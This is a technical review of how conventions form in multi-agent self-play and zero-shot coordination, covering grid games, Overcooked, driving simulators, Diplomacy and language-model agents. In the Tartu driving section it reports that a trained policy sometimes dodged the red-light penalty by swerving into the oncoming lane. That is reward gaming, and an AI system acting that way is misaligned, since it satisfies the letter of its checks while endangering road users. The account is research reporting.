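the average of S(π, π, m) over all environments m

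This is ordinary self-play, except that the environment changes from one episode to the next.

The first test was a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid that contains two green squares. They lose 1 point for each step and gain 3 points for every step they spend on different green squares. In the fixed version of the game, both squares are equally far from both agents. One agent can go up while the other goes down, or the reverse, and agents from separate self-play runs often go to the same square when paired.

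An ideal pair needs three steps to reach the squares, which costs 3 points, and then gains 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps. The total is 191 out of a possible 200, or 0.955. Agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation scored 0.931 with partners from other seeds, although Jha and colleagues had kept this layout out of their training. A pair that arrives after k steps scores

(2(100 − k) − k)/200 = 1 − 0.015k

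so the shortfall of 0.024 is equivalent to arriving about 1.6 steps late. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored lower, although they had practised in this very layout with a population of partners. They failed when the squares and starting positions moved, whereas the cross-environment agents scored 0.966 in 100 new layouts.

The formula suggests that random layouts help because they usually make one plan score higher than the other. If one plan takes one step and the other takes five, they score 0.985 and 0.925, so agents in every training run have the same reason to prefer the shorter one. Agents therefore learn to choose by distance, which both interpret the same way. When the distances are equal, they must still watch each other. Agents without a recurrent network, and so without a memory of the episode, never achieved a positive score in training.

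If this explanation is right, training in varied environments should not remove a convention that applies in all of them. Every road has a left and a right side, so a driver trained on a million different roads could still learn to keep left on all of them, while a driver from another training run learned to keep right.

Two further experiments are consistent with this limit. In one, Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares to Dual Destination, so that agents could score on either colour and had four plans to choose from. In new layouts, the cross-play score of the cross-environment agents fell by more than half, to 0.446, which was still far above the 0.005 scored by agents trained with a population. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from clashing plans and how much from the task being harder to learn.

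Zhang and colleagues provide clearer evidence from a foraging task in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Cross-environment agents coped well with new goal positions when paired with a familiar partner, but their scores dropped with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and layouts. A rule such as "go to the goal further left" would produce this pattern, because it works in every layout but only with a partner that also follows it. Zhang and colleagues did not identify the rules their agents used, but concluded that varied environments alone do not prevent conventions from forming in this task.

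### Generated kitchens

For a larger test, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates Overcooked kitchens. It starts with only the walls of one of five standard kitchens. It then places one set of onions, plates, pots and delivery points where the cooks can reach them, and a second set on any free stretch of wall. Finally, it places the cooks and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, all of them solvable.

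Six seeds of each method were trained for 3 billion steps. The comparison methods were plain self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. Each comparison method trained a separate agent for each of the five standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents had not trained on any of these kitchens, yet they had the highest average cross-play score on them, at about 131.

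In 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored 0. This is weak evidence about conventions, because an agent that cannot navigate a new kitchen will fail with any partner. The result in the standard kitchens is more informative, since the other agents were familiar with those kitchens and still coordinated less well.

Jha and colleagues paired agents trained with different methods to check that the six seeds had not all learned the same routine. The cross-environment agents did about as well with these partners as agents trained with a population did. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, where the cooks move around a central counter, one self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise. The two struggled to work together, but a cross-environment agent worked with both.

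But the cross-environment agents had not all learned the same routine. Zhang and colleagues placed eight of them in identical situations and compared their choices. In the bottom left corner of a ring-shaped kitchen, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. On a measure that is 0 when all agents act alike, they averaged 0.299 over the five standard kitchens. Their preferences were therefore nearly as varied as those of a population trained in the usual way for Fictitious Co-Play, which averaged 0.309. Their high cross-play scores suggest that they could depart from their own preferences when a partner got in the way.

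Familiarity with more situations may explain this flexibility. Gessler and colleagues traced much of the cross-play gap in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar situations, and an agent trained in thousands of generated kitchens will rarely face one when its partner does something unexpected. Jha and colleagues' records of where agents went fit this explanation. In Counter Circuit, self-play agents kept to a fixed route and tended to use only one of the two pots, while cross-environment agents covered the kitchen more evenly and used both. The explanation gives less reason to expect a benefit in kitchens where one cook must signal a recipe to the other, since a cook can be familiar with a situation and still not know what a signal means.

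### Results with people, and the cost of specialising

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agents scored higher with people than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play did, but lower than agents trained by E3T. On the questionnaires, though, people rated the cross-environment agents highest for adapting to them, consistency and enjoyment, and lowest for frustration.

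The way the cross-environment agents avoided collisions may account for both results. They collided with people less often than any other agents did, and Jha and colleagues noticed that they moved out of the way even when this slowed them down. They also adapted to people who were playing badly, which made them pleasant partners but could lower the score. The E3T agents had trained in the two test kitchens, but this advantage cannot be the only reason they scored higher, because another version of the cross-environment agents had also trained there and still scored lower than E3T.

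To make that version, Jha and colleagues trained agents from many kitchens for another 100 million steps of self-play in a single standard kitchen. This fine-tuning raised cross-play in that kitchen well above that of any other method, but lowered the average score in the 100 new kitchens to about 42, below that of the original agents.

During fine-tuning, only one kitchen affected the reward, so nothing stopped the agents from losing skills they needed in other kitchens. The gain is more surprising, because self-play in a single kitchen normally produces incompatible agents. A likely reason is that the broad training had given all the agents similar habits, so they began fine-tuning on the same side of the threshold between conventions.

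Adding varied partners to varied kitchens did not help at first. When Jha and colleagues combined their method with E3T, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The noisy partners slowed learning so much that the combined agents reached only half the training reward in the same time. Zhang and colleagues later made a combination work by training the partners first and freezing them.

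### Did impossible kitchens cause an earlier failure?

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, had already built a benchmark for cooperation with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. They used unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses the training environments, typically ones the agent can still learn from. Jha and colleagues say the resulting agents did poorly with new partners in new kitchens, and point out that this approach did not rule out impossible kitchens, such as one where neither cook can reach a pot.

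Agents score 0 in impossible kitchens whatever they do, so these kitchens would waste training time but give agents no incentive to prefer one convention to another. Losing practice time should lower scores with familiar partners as well as new ones. If some of the test kitchens were impossible too, they would reduce self-play and cross-play scores by the same proportion, and the cross-play gap would shrink. Impossible kitchens therefore explain weak cooking better than they explain trouble with new partners.

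The foraging task shows that agents can have trouble with unfamiliar partners even when every layout is solvable. The cross-environment agents did well in new layouts with familiar partners, but their scores fell when the partner changed, so the layouts were not the obstacle.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and trained an agent on an automatically chosen sequence of them. When paired with a partner that imitated human play, this agent scored higher than the comparison agents in five unseen kitchens, so automatic selection of kitchens does not seem to be the obstacle either.

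A direct test would be to train the same agents twice, once with impossible kitchens and once without, and compare the cross-play gaps. Jha and colleagues did not do this, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

### How traffic and sensor noise changed the rules of the road

All these experiments varied the environment to make agents less dependent on any one routine. In an early study, *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) examined how features of a simulated driving environment decide which rules agents learn. They rewarded cars for reaching a destination and penalised them for collisions, leaving the road, jerky driving and slow progress. The reward included no term for lanes or traffic lights.

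The cars had a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions. Pal and colleagues randomly deleted a share of the lidar readings and varied the number of cars.

| Condition | What the cars learned |
|---|---|
| One car at a crossing | To ignore the traffic signal |
| More cars at the crossing | To obey the signal more often |
| More sensor noise at the crossing | To obey the signal more often and slow down earlier |
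| Few cars, free to choose their paths | To circle the crossing as if it were a roundabout |
| Eight cars, free to choose their paths | To drive in two lanes, both on the right side of the road |
| 25% or 50% of readings deleted | To keep to lanes more consistently |
| 75% of readings deleted | Little, because training went poorly |

A simple calculation shows why traffic and noise both made the signals useful. Suppose a car at a red signal meets crossing traffic with probability d and notices it in time with probability s. If a collision costs 1 and waiting costs w, stopping is better when

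d(1 − s) > w

With w = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a car that notices 90% of crossing traffic has an expected loss from collisions of 0.05. This is less than w, so the car does better to ignore the signal. If it notices only 60%, the expected loss is 0.2 and it should wait. A lone car has d = 0, so it never needs to wait. The same reasoning applies to other sources of information. When Pal and colleagues let each car send a one-bit message to the car behind, the messages revealed more about the sender's direction as the sensors got worse.

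These conditions explain why the cars used the signals, but not what each signal came to mean. The cars saw the state of a traffic light as one of three numbers, with no colours attached, so which number meant "stop" was a convention. To draw their charts, Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained policy and work out which number its cars treated as red.

The highway experiment also shows which part of a rule is useful and which part is arbitrary. All traffic moved in one direction, and some cars could go faster than others. The faster cars moved to the right and the slower ones to the left, which kept slow cars from blocking fast ones. People in countries that drive on the right do the opposite and keep the left lane for overtaking. Separating traffic by speed helped everyone, but nothing about the simulated road favoured either side for the faster cars.

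All the cars in each experiment used the same network, so the study does not show whether cars from separate runs could have shared a road.

### What Gigaflow got from its rewards and randomisation

Driving simulators have since become far larger. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, without human driving data. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents and achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks. Its driving was also realistic compared with that of human drivers.

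*TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as combining self-play with domain randomisation, which means training under randomly varied conditions so that the policy can cope with new ones. *SHRED* (2026) attributes the variety among Gigaflow's drivers mainly to conditioning variables, which are extra inputs to a single network that all the drivers share.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a later study from the University of Tartu, describes how this works, using rewards modelled on Gigaflow's. Each driver receives a random set of coefficients that determine how much it loses for a collision, leaving the road, running a red light or braking too hard. The network receives these coefficients along with information about the traffic, so it can learn to drive carefully with one set and recklessly with another. The other drivers then get practice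 with both careful and reckless drivers.

In the Tartu study, the coefficients had the intended effect. Both vehicles had collision coefficients below 0.1 in only 1% of pairs, but these pairs accounted for 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a coefficient below 0.1.

This randomisation gives drivers different priorities, but the map and the reward determine which side of the road they all use. In the Tartu version, 90% of vehicles start out facing along their lane, and drivers are rewarded for staying near the lane's centre and penalised for facing against its direction. With the largest coefficient, the penalty for facing the wrong way for one second is about as large as the reward for reaching a waypoint on the route. On a map where traffic keeps right, drivers from every training run will therefore keep right. This may partly explain why Gigaflow's policy did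 well on benchmarks with vehicles it had not trained with.

### Giving way in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues hope to deploy a policy on a real vehicle, so in the Tartu study they trained theirs on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. The map included the lines where drivers on side roads must give way, but the reward included no penalty for crossing them.

Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios in which one vehicle approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. No collisions occurred, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, contrary to the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the order in which the vehicles went changed in only one scenario.

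The vehicles were clearly coordinating, but apparently not by the stop lines. Both ran the same policy, so they could coordinate as long as it chose compatible actions from the two positions. The policy could have used speed, distance or the shape of the junction to decide which vehicle went first, but the study does not establish which of these it used.

A human driver on the side road would usually stop, so both vehicles might wait, which is safe but slow. The greater danger is a human driver on the main road who expects the other vehicle to stop. Tests in CARLA, a simulator with its own traffic, showed both problems. Sometimes the policy's vehicle pulled out to pass another while a third was coming towards it. It and the oncoming vehicle braked, and then neither moved. Two of the policy's collisions happened because it failed to give way at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude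 that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised vehicles for crossing it. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the line, then driving through the junction. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found this manoeuvre in about 16%. Most of the others came from a difference in definitions, since CARLA also counts vehicles that have crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. Gigaflow's policy committed almost no red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow's lights and penalties worked in much the same way. They have no explanation for the difference.

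When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The policy had little reason to learn the human rule because the simulated pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and crossed both at crosswalks and elsewhere. They never waited for a driver to let them go, so stopping for someone at the kerb brought no benefit.

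Vehicles did reliably learn one human rule, which is to change into the correct lane before turning. They did this in 127 of the 128 scenarios where a vehicle began in the wrong lane for its turn. Turning from the wrong lane risks a collision with traffic in the next lane, so the ordinary penalties were enough to teach this rule. Those penalties aren't enough to teach vehicles to give way to the main road, because letting the side road go first avoids a collision equally well.

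### Drivers from separate runs that were compatible

The Tartu vehicles agreed with one another because they shared a policy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drivers trained in separate runs would also agree. Its method, NOMAD, takes a network that imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston, and trains it by self-play on a map of another, such as Singapore. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty keeps the new policy close to the original imitation policy.

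Adapting agents from Boston to Singapore raised the share of vehicles that reached their goals from 42% to more than 90%. Wang and colleagues then paired agents trained from five different random seeds, matching each seed with every other, and did the same for two more pairs of cities and at many stages of training. Average success in cross-play, where agents from different seeds drive together, was always within half a percentage point of success in self-play. At the most successful stage for Singapore, both were 94.3%.

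Wang and colleagues credit the human driving data. All the runs started from an imitation of human drivers and were penalised for departing from it, so they had little opportunity to develop different habits. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that self-play without such an anchor can drift from human behaviour and produce drivers that cannot coordinate safely with people. But the runs appear to share a starting network, which would make them less independent than the agents zero-shot coordination is meant to cover, those built by separate developers, because two companies would each have their own imitation of human driving.

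The map is another possible reason. Before adaptation, a policy from Singapore kept left in Boston and caused head-on collisions. After self-play on the Boston map it kept right, even though the penalty favoured the driving it had learned in Singapore. The program that sets up each episode places vehicles and goals on the new city's lanes, so a vehicle in Boston starts on the right and usually has a goal on the right. Moving to the left would put it in the path of other vehicles. This is like starting every run of the drivers' game well on one side of the threshold.

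The side of the road was only a small part of what the policy had to learn. When Wang and colleagues also tested the Boston policy, without adaptation, on a mirror image of the Singapore map, where traffic keeps right, its success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. Most of the difficulty came from other differences between the cities, such as narrower lanes, and good solutions to these may be much the same in every run.

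The test may also have missed some disagreements. Each episode lasted nine seconds, and many vehicles could probably reach their goals without coordinating with others. If 1% of vehicles had to settle who goes first, and mismatched policies failed in half of those cases, average success would fall by half a percentage point, about as much as the largest difference Wang and colleagues observed. The 63 Tartu scenarios each put two vehicles on a collision course, so they would be a more sensitive test for drivers from separate runs.

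The drivers succeeded less often when the other vehicles replayed recorded human journeys. Wang and colleagues suggest that their drivers had learned to merge and give way in ways that relied on others responding in kind. A replayed vehicle cannot respond, so even a driver that shared every human convention would succeed less often.

The results from Tartu and NOMAD are therefore compatible. Drivers from separate runs may agree on who should give way even when the traffic rules say otherwise, since neither reward included that rule. It is less clear whether the map alone would have made NOMAD's drivers agree. Wang and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on the Singapore map, with no human data. These reached their goals 99% of the time but drove less like people, with a realism score of 0.65 to 0.70 compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. The reported cross-play tests cover only the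 anchored policies. Pairing the policies trained from scratch would show how much of the agreement came from the map and how much from the human data.

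## Using human data to select the conventions people follow

A learner that trains only through self-play cannot find out which convention the people it later meets will use. This doesn't matter in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods for these games reach a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. Self-play has no such guarantee in cooperative games, however much computing power the learner has, because many conventions would work and people may use only a few of them. For example, agents that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

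Recordings of people can show which convention they follow, and a few may be enough. Suppose self-play always produces skilled drivers, but half of them keep left and half keep right. A brief recording of local traffic would show which drivers will fit in, though it would teach an agent almost nothing about steering. An agent that also learns from rewards needs only enough examples to tell the workable conventions apart, whereas one that only imitates needs examples of most situations it will face.

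### Adding observations to self-play

An early method built on this idea is observationally augmented self-play, which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) introduced in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They assume that the agent will join a group with a stable convention, and that it has a small set of observations from that group. Each observation pairs a state s with the action a that a member took in it. The agents train together in simulation, and each adjusts its policy π to increase

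expected reward + λ × the sum of log π(a|s) over the observations

The first term is ordinary self-play. The second, weighted by λ, is an imitation term that rises as the policy gives more probability to the observed actions.

The drivers' game shows how the extra term shifts the threshold between conventions. Suppose both learners keep left with probability x, and each has one observation of someone keeping left. The reward alone changes x at a rate of 2x − 1, which is negative below 1/2. With the observation, the rate becomes

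2x − 1 + λ/x

With λ = 0.1, this is positive for every x above 0.36, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.36. When λ is above 1/8, it is positive for every x, so every starting point leads to the left convention.

In the same calculation, with λ = 0.1, learners that start below 0.36 get stuck at about 0.14, where they mostly keep right but sometimes go left. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a constant imitation term can create equilibria that the original game does not have, and suggest reducing λ to zero during training. In their experiments, a fixed λ of 1 caused no visible problems.

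They also proved that observations enlarge the set of starting policies that lead to the group's convention, for a simpler learning rule in which two players take turns switching to their best response. The observations affect only the starting policy, whose action in each observed state is replaced with the observed one. The proof assumes that the players always settle on a convention, and that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response does too. Every starting policy that already led to the group's convention then still does, and at least one possible observation makes additional starting policies lead to it.

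Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the full method in three environments. In the first, ten cars drove around a grid, and 20 runs of self-play produced some groups that kept left and others that kept right. Twenty observations, two for each car, were enough for a new agent to learn its group's convention. An agent trained only to imitate the same observations drove badly.

In the second, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using one of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. A speaker could learn the group's code by imitation alone, since it had only three symbols to learn. A listener also had to learn how to move, and imitation alone failed badly even with hundreds of observations, but imitation combined with self-play needed relatively few.

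The third experiment was a stag hunt on a grid, where a plant was worth 1 point and a stag was worth 5 points to each agent if both reached it together. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt together. To get a group that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents with altered payoffs and recorded them. New agents that trained on the original payoffs with a moderate number of these recordings often learned to hunt, and they outscored pairs that had trained together without recordings. Observations can therefore lead learners to a convention that self-play would almost never reach. In all three experiments, though, the observed group was made up of artificial agents.

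### Observing actions without their causes

Recording a state can be harder than recording an action. A French driver in England can see that everyone keeps left without knowing what each English driver saw or thought. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) uses this example to motivate a variant that adds a third term to the objective. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the learner's actions from the group's recorded actions, and the third term rewards the learner when the discriminator mistakes its actions for the group's. As a result, the learner's overall mix of actions comes to resemble the group's.

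Matching how often the group takes each action narrows the search. With ten equally likely situations and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that always act the same way in the same situation. If the group takes the first action in nine of the ten situations, only 10 of these policies match that frequency. If it takes each action half the time, 252 match.

Frequencies alone don't show which action belongs to which situation, so the learner still needs some complete observations. In a task where one agent guided another to a target, the discriminator gave no advantage with zero or one complete observation, but it helped with a few more. In each of three tasks, Tucker and colleagues found that, at some number of complete observations, their method matched the alternatives given twice as many. But an unrepresentative sample of actions can do harm. If it contains only one action, the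 discriminator pushes the learner to repeat that action in every situation.

### Diplomacy with and without a human anchor

Diplomacy was a much harder test. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another player's move, but only if the support order matches the move exactly. In the no-press version, players cannot send messages, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

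Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which involves no cooperation. In the seven-player game, they placed one agent among six copies of another, so an agent that does as well as the others scores 14.3% on average. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games.

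| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did very well among copies of itself and slightly below average among agents that played like people. The two DORA runs also did badly with each other, which suggests that self-play reached a different convention each time.

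Starting from human play did not solve the problem. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues began one agent's training from a policy that imitated people, then let it continue in self-play. As training went on, it became worse at predicting human moves. They therefore kept the human influence in place throughout training. They fitted an anchor policy τ to human games, left it unchanged, and had each player maximise

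expected score − λ × D(π‖τ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. The policy that maximises this objective gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose A nine times in ten and B once. If A and B are equally good, the policy keeps those proportions for any λ. If B is worth 0.1 more, its probability rises to 23% with λ = 0.1 and to almost 100% with λ = 0.01. The anchor thus settles choices between equally good actions, while a small enough λ lets the agent correct people's mistakes.

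The resulting agent, Diplodocus, modeled players as differing in how closely they follow the human policy, and used a low λ for its own moves. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where each game had one agent and six anonymous humans. They scored 27% and 26% on average, while DORA scored 13%. Another agent, trained as a best response to a policy that imitated people, scored 23%. Each agent played 50 games and the standard errors were three to four points, so only DORA was clearly behind. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

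### Spiced self-play

Diplodocus drew on a large collection of human games. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data an anchor needs in simulated driving. Their method, spiced self-play, has three steps:

1. Fit an anchor policy τ to recordings of human driving, so that it gives high probability to what the driver did in each situation.
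2. Freeze the anchor.
3. Train a new policy π from scratch in self-play, with a penalty for diverging from the anchor.

In the third step, training minimises

L(π) = L_PPO(π) + λ × the average of D(τ(·|o)‖π(·|o)) over the observations o that the learner encounters

L_PPO is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and minimising it raises the reward. A driver earns 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. There are no other reward terms, whereas Gigaflow needed nine. The weight λ was 0.075. For a single observation, the divergence is

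D(τ‖π) = the sum of τ(a|o) × log(τ(a|o)/π(a|o)) over all actions a

The average covers situations the learner encounters, which may not appear in any recording. Lerer and Peysakhovich's imitation term applies only to recorded situations. A frozen anchor can give probabilities for any situation, although they may be poor estimates if it was trained on little data.

The recordings were nine-second scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. In each scene, the anchor learned only from the Waymo car, which an expert human was driving. Self-play then ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

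In the main test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while all other road users replayed their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The last row shows results for SMART, a model trained by imitation on the full dataset of about 52 days.

| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal without incident |
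|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Full dataset, imitation only | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation model. More data brought no clear further reduction, since the last three anchored results are within the margin of error of one another. Ten minutes was too little, because it lowered at-fault collisions but raised total collisions, perhaps because the car behaved in ways that led replayed traffic to run into it. The anchor from 10 minutes of data also drove poorly by itself, reaching its goal without incident in only 24% of scenes.

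However, the last column shows that the policy succeeded no more often with 30 minutes of data than without any, because it left the road more often. Its collisions were milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Much of the improvement may have come from slower driving. PPO discounts later rewards, so the unanchored policy, trained without human data, learned to reach its goal quickly, in 3.8 seconds on average. The anchored policy took 6.4 seconds, and Cornelisse and colleagues report that it also kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions. Compared with the human recordings, the unanchored policy's error along the direction of travel was more than five times its sideways error, so it mostly took the human route at the wrong speed. Because driving too fast is dangerous under any convention,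 training an unanchored policy with a speed penalty would show how many of the avoided collisions depended on learning how people coordinate.

The 30-minute figure does not count all the human information used. Self-play also took its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. As with NOMAD's drivers, this information can already lead cars to drive on the correct side of the road. With only 10 scenes and the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14%.

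### A larger reference model

*SPACeR* anchors self-play to a reference model trained on the same Waymo data. The reference model has about 3.2 million parameters and takes the whole scene as input, while the learner has about 65,000 and takes only its surroundings. In addition to the divergence penalty, the learner receives a reward of log π_ref(a|s) for each action, where π_ref is the reference model's policy.

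SPACeR uses the divergence D(π‖π_ref), where π is the learner's policy and π_ref is the human reference, while spiced self-play uses the reverse. Suppose people at a junction wait half the time and go half the time, and the learner waits 99% of the time. The divergence is 1.61 in spiced self-play and 0.64 in SPACeR. If people wait 99% of the time and the learner half the time, the two values swap. Spiced self-play therefore puts more weight on keeping everything people commonly do, while SPACeR puts more on avoiding what they rarely do.

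SPACeR raised a standard realism score, which measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. The reference model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times slower. Nearly all the gain came from the divergence penalty rather than the added reward. The reference model did not have to be very good, since a small one that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732.

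This agrees with the result of Cornelisse and colleagues, whose realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and stayed there with more data. The scores don't show which method is better, because the studies used different simulators and training lengths. In SPACeR's main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists also followed their recorded paths during training. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this mixes the reference model's influence with that of the recorded people, and they had the learner control every road user instead.

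The realism score also has a weakness, because it rewards repeating what the recorded driver did even when a different choice is safe. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, while the SPACeR policy drove safely straight on and received a low score for staying on the road.

### Replayed people do not react

Replayed drivers cannot respond to the car under test, so a policy can do well among them without being able to coordinate. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly among replayed traffic, the agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of such scenes, fewer than any policy in the table above. Among copies of themselves, they collided in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases, compared with 0.2% for agents trained by spiced self-play with 30 minutes of data.

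The researchers also tested their policies with cars that follow the centre of the lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. They used the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. The table gives at-fault collision rates.

| Human data | With replayed people | With reactive cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
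| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Human data generally helped less when the other cars could react, and with 3 hours of data it gave almost no benefit. The imitation model's at-fault rate with replayed people was 2.7%, so spiced self-play was also no longer clearly better on that measure, although it still reached its goal far more often.

Reactive cars only partly substitute for people, because they respond according to a formula that covers little beyond keeping a safe distance. Neither test shows what happens when two drivers reach a junction together and each adjusts to the other. The Diplomacy tournament put agents among people who could respond to them, and driving research needs a comparable test.

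### Whose conventions the data carry

An anchor reproduces the habits of the people who supplied its data. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that 30 minutes of data may have been enough partly because Waymo's recordings are so similar to one another. Their anchor was also trained only on expert drivers in one company's cars, who may be more cautious than the public.

Self-play in a new city does little to correct habits from elsewhere, because the simulation contains no local drivers. All the cars share the same anchor, so if it favours letting cars from the side road go first, they all learn to expect that, and the reward gives them no reason to change. The map can correct some habits, such as which side of the road cars drive on in the study by Wang and colleagues, but it may not show local customs for merging or giving way.

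Pooling recordings from many places doesn't solve this by itself. If half the data come from countries that drive on the left, an anchor without location information will give each side a probability of 1/2, and the choice will again depend on the map or on chance. Designers would have to give the anchor the location of each recording as an input, or fit a separate anchor for each place. If half an hour of driving is enough for each place, collecting the data would take little effort.

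## Coordination between language model agents that never trained together

Developers increasingly combine agents built on different language models, for example to work on the same software. These agents have not trained together on the task, so any convention they share must come from text that both models learned from, the task description, or an instruction that both developers supply.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found that leading models often fail to coordinate even in tiny games. But in a follow-up from the same month with newer models, Chirra and colleagues found that agents that write and test their own programs outperform every earlier method on two hard benchmarks.

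### What models share before they meet

Most large models train on overlapping text, which could give them similar habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to open-ended prompts and found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that this comparison lacks a proper baseline. Two answers to the same prompt usually have the same language, topic and approximate length, so they look fairly similar even if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

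In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to choose the same answer as an unknown partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They tended to rely on the order or central position of the options and missed answers that stood out for cultural reasons. When prompted to choose the option most culturally relevant to people, they did as well as people or better.

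Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families. More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a list whose order was random.

Models therefore share some tendencies. Whether an agent should rely on one of them depends on how strong the tendency is and how bad a mistake would be.

### The Cat and Dog game

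Hayler and colleagues examined this problem most closely in Cat and Dog, a game that Hu and colleagues introduced with Off-Belief Learning. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely. Bob is behind a wall and cannot see the animal. Alice chooses one of four actions:

- turn on a light that Bob can see, at no cost
- leave the light off, at no cost
- remove the wall, which costs 5 points and shows Bob the animal
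- end the game for 1 point

Bob can then end the game and earn 0.5 points, or guess the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. The players share all gains and losses.

"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions. If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability c, and always guesses, signalling is worth

10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10

With an unknown partner who is equally likely to hold either convention, c is 1/2 and the signal is worth 0 points on average. Removing the wall guarantees −5 + 10 = 5 points. Signalling is better only when c is above 3/4, so a slight shared preference for one convention isn't enough. If 60% of partners took "on" to mean "cat", a signal based on that convention would be worth only 2 points on average.

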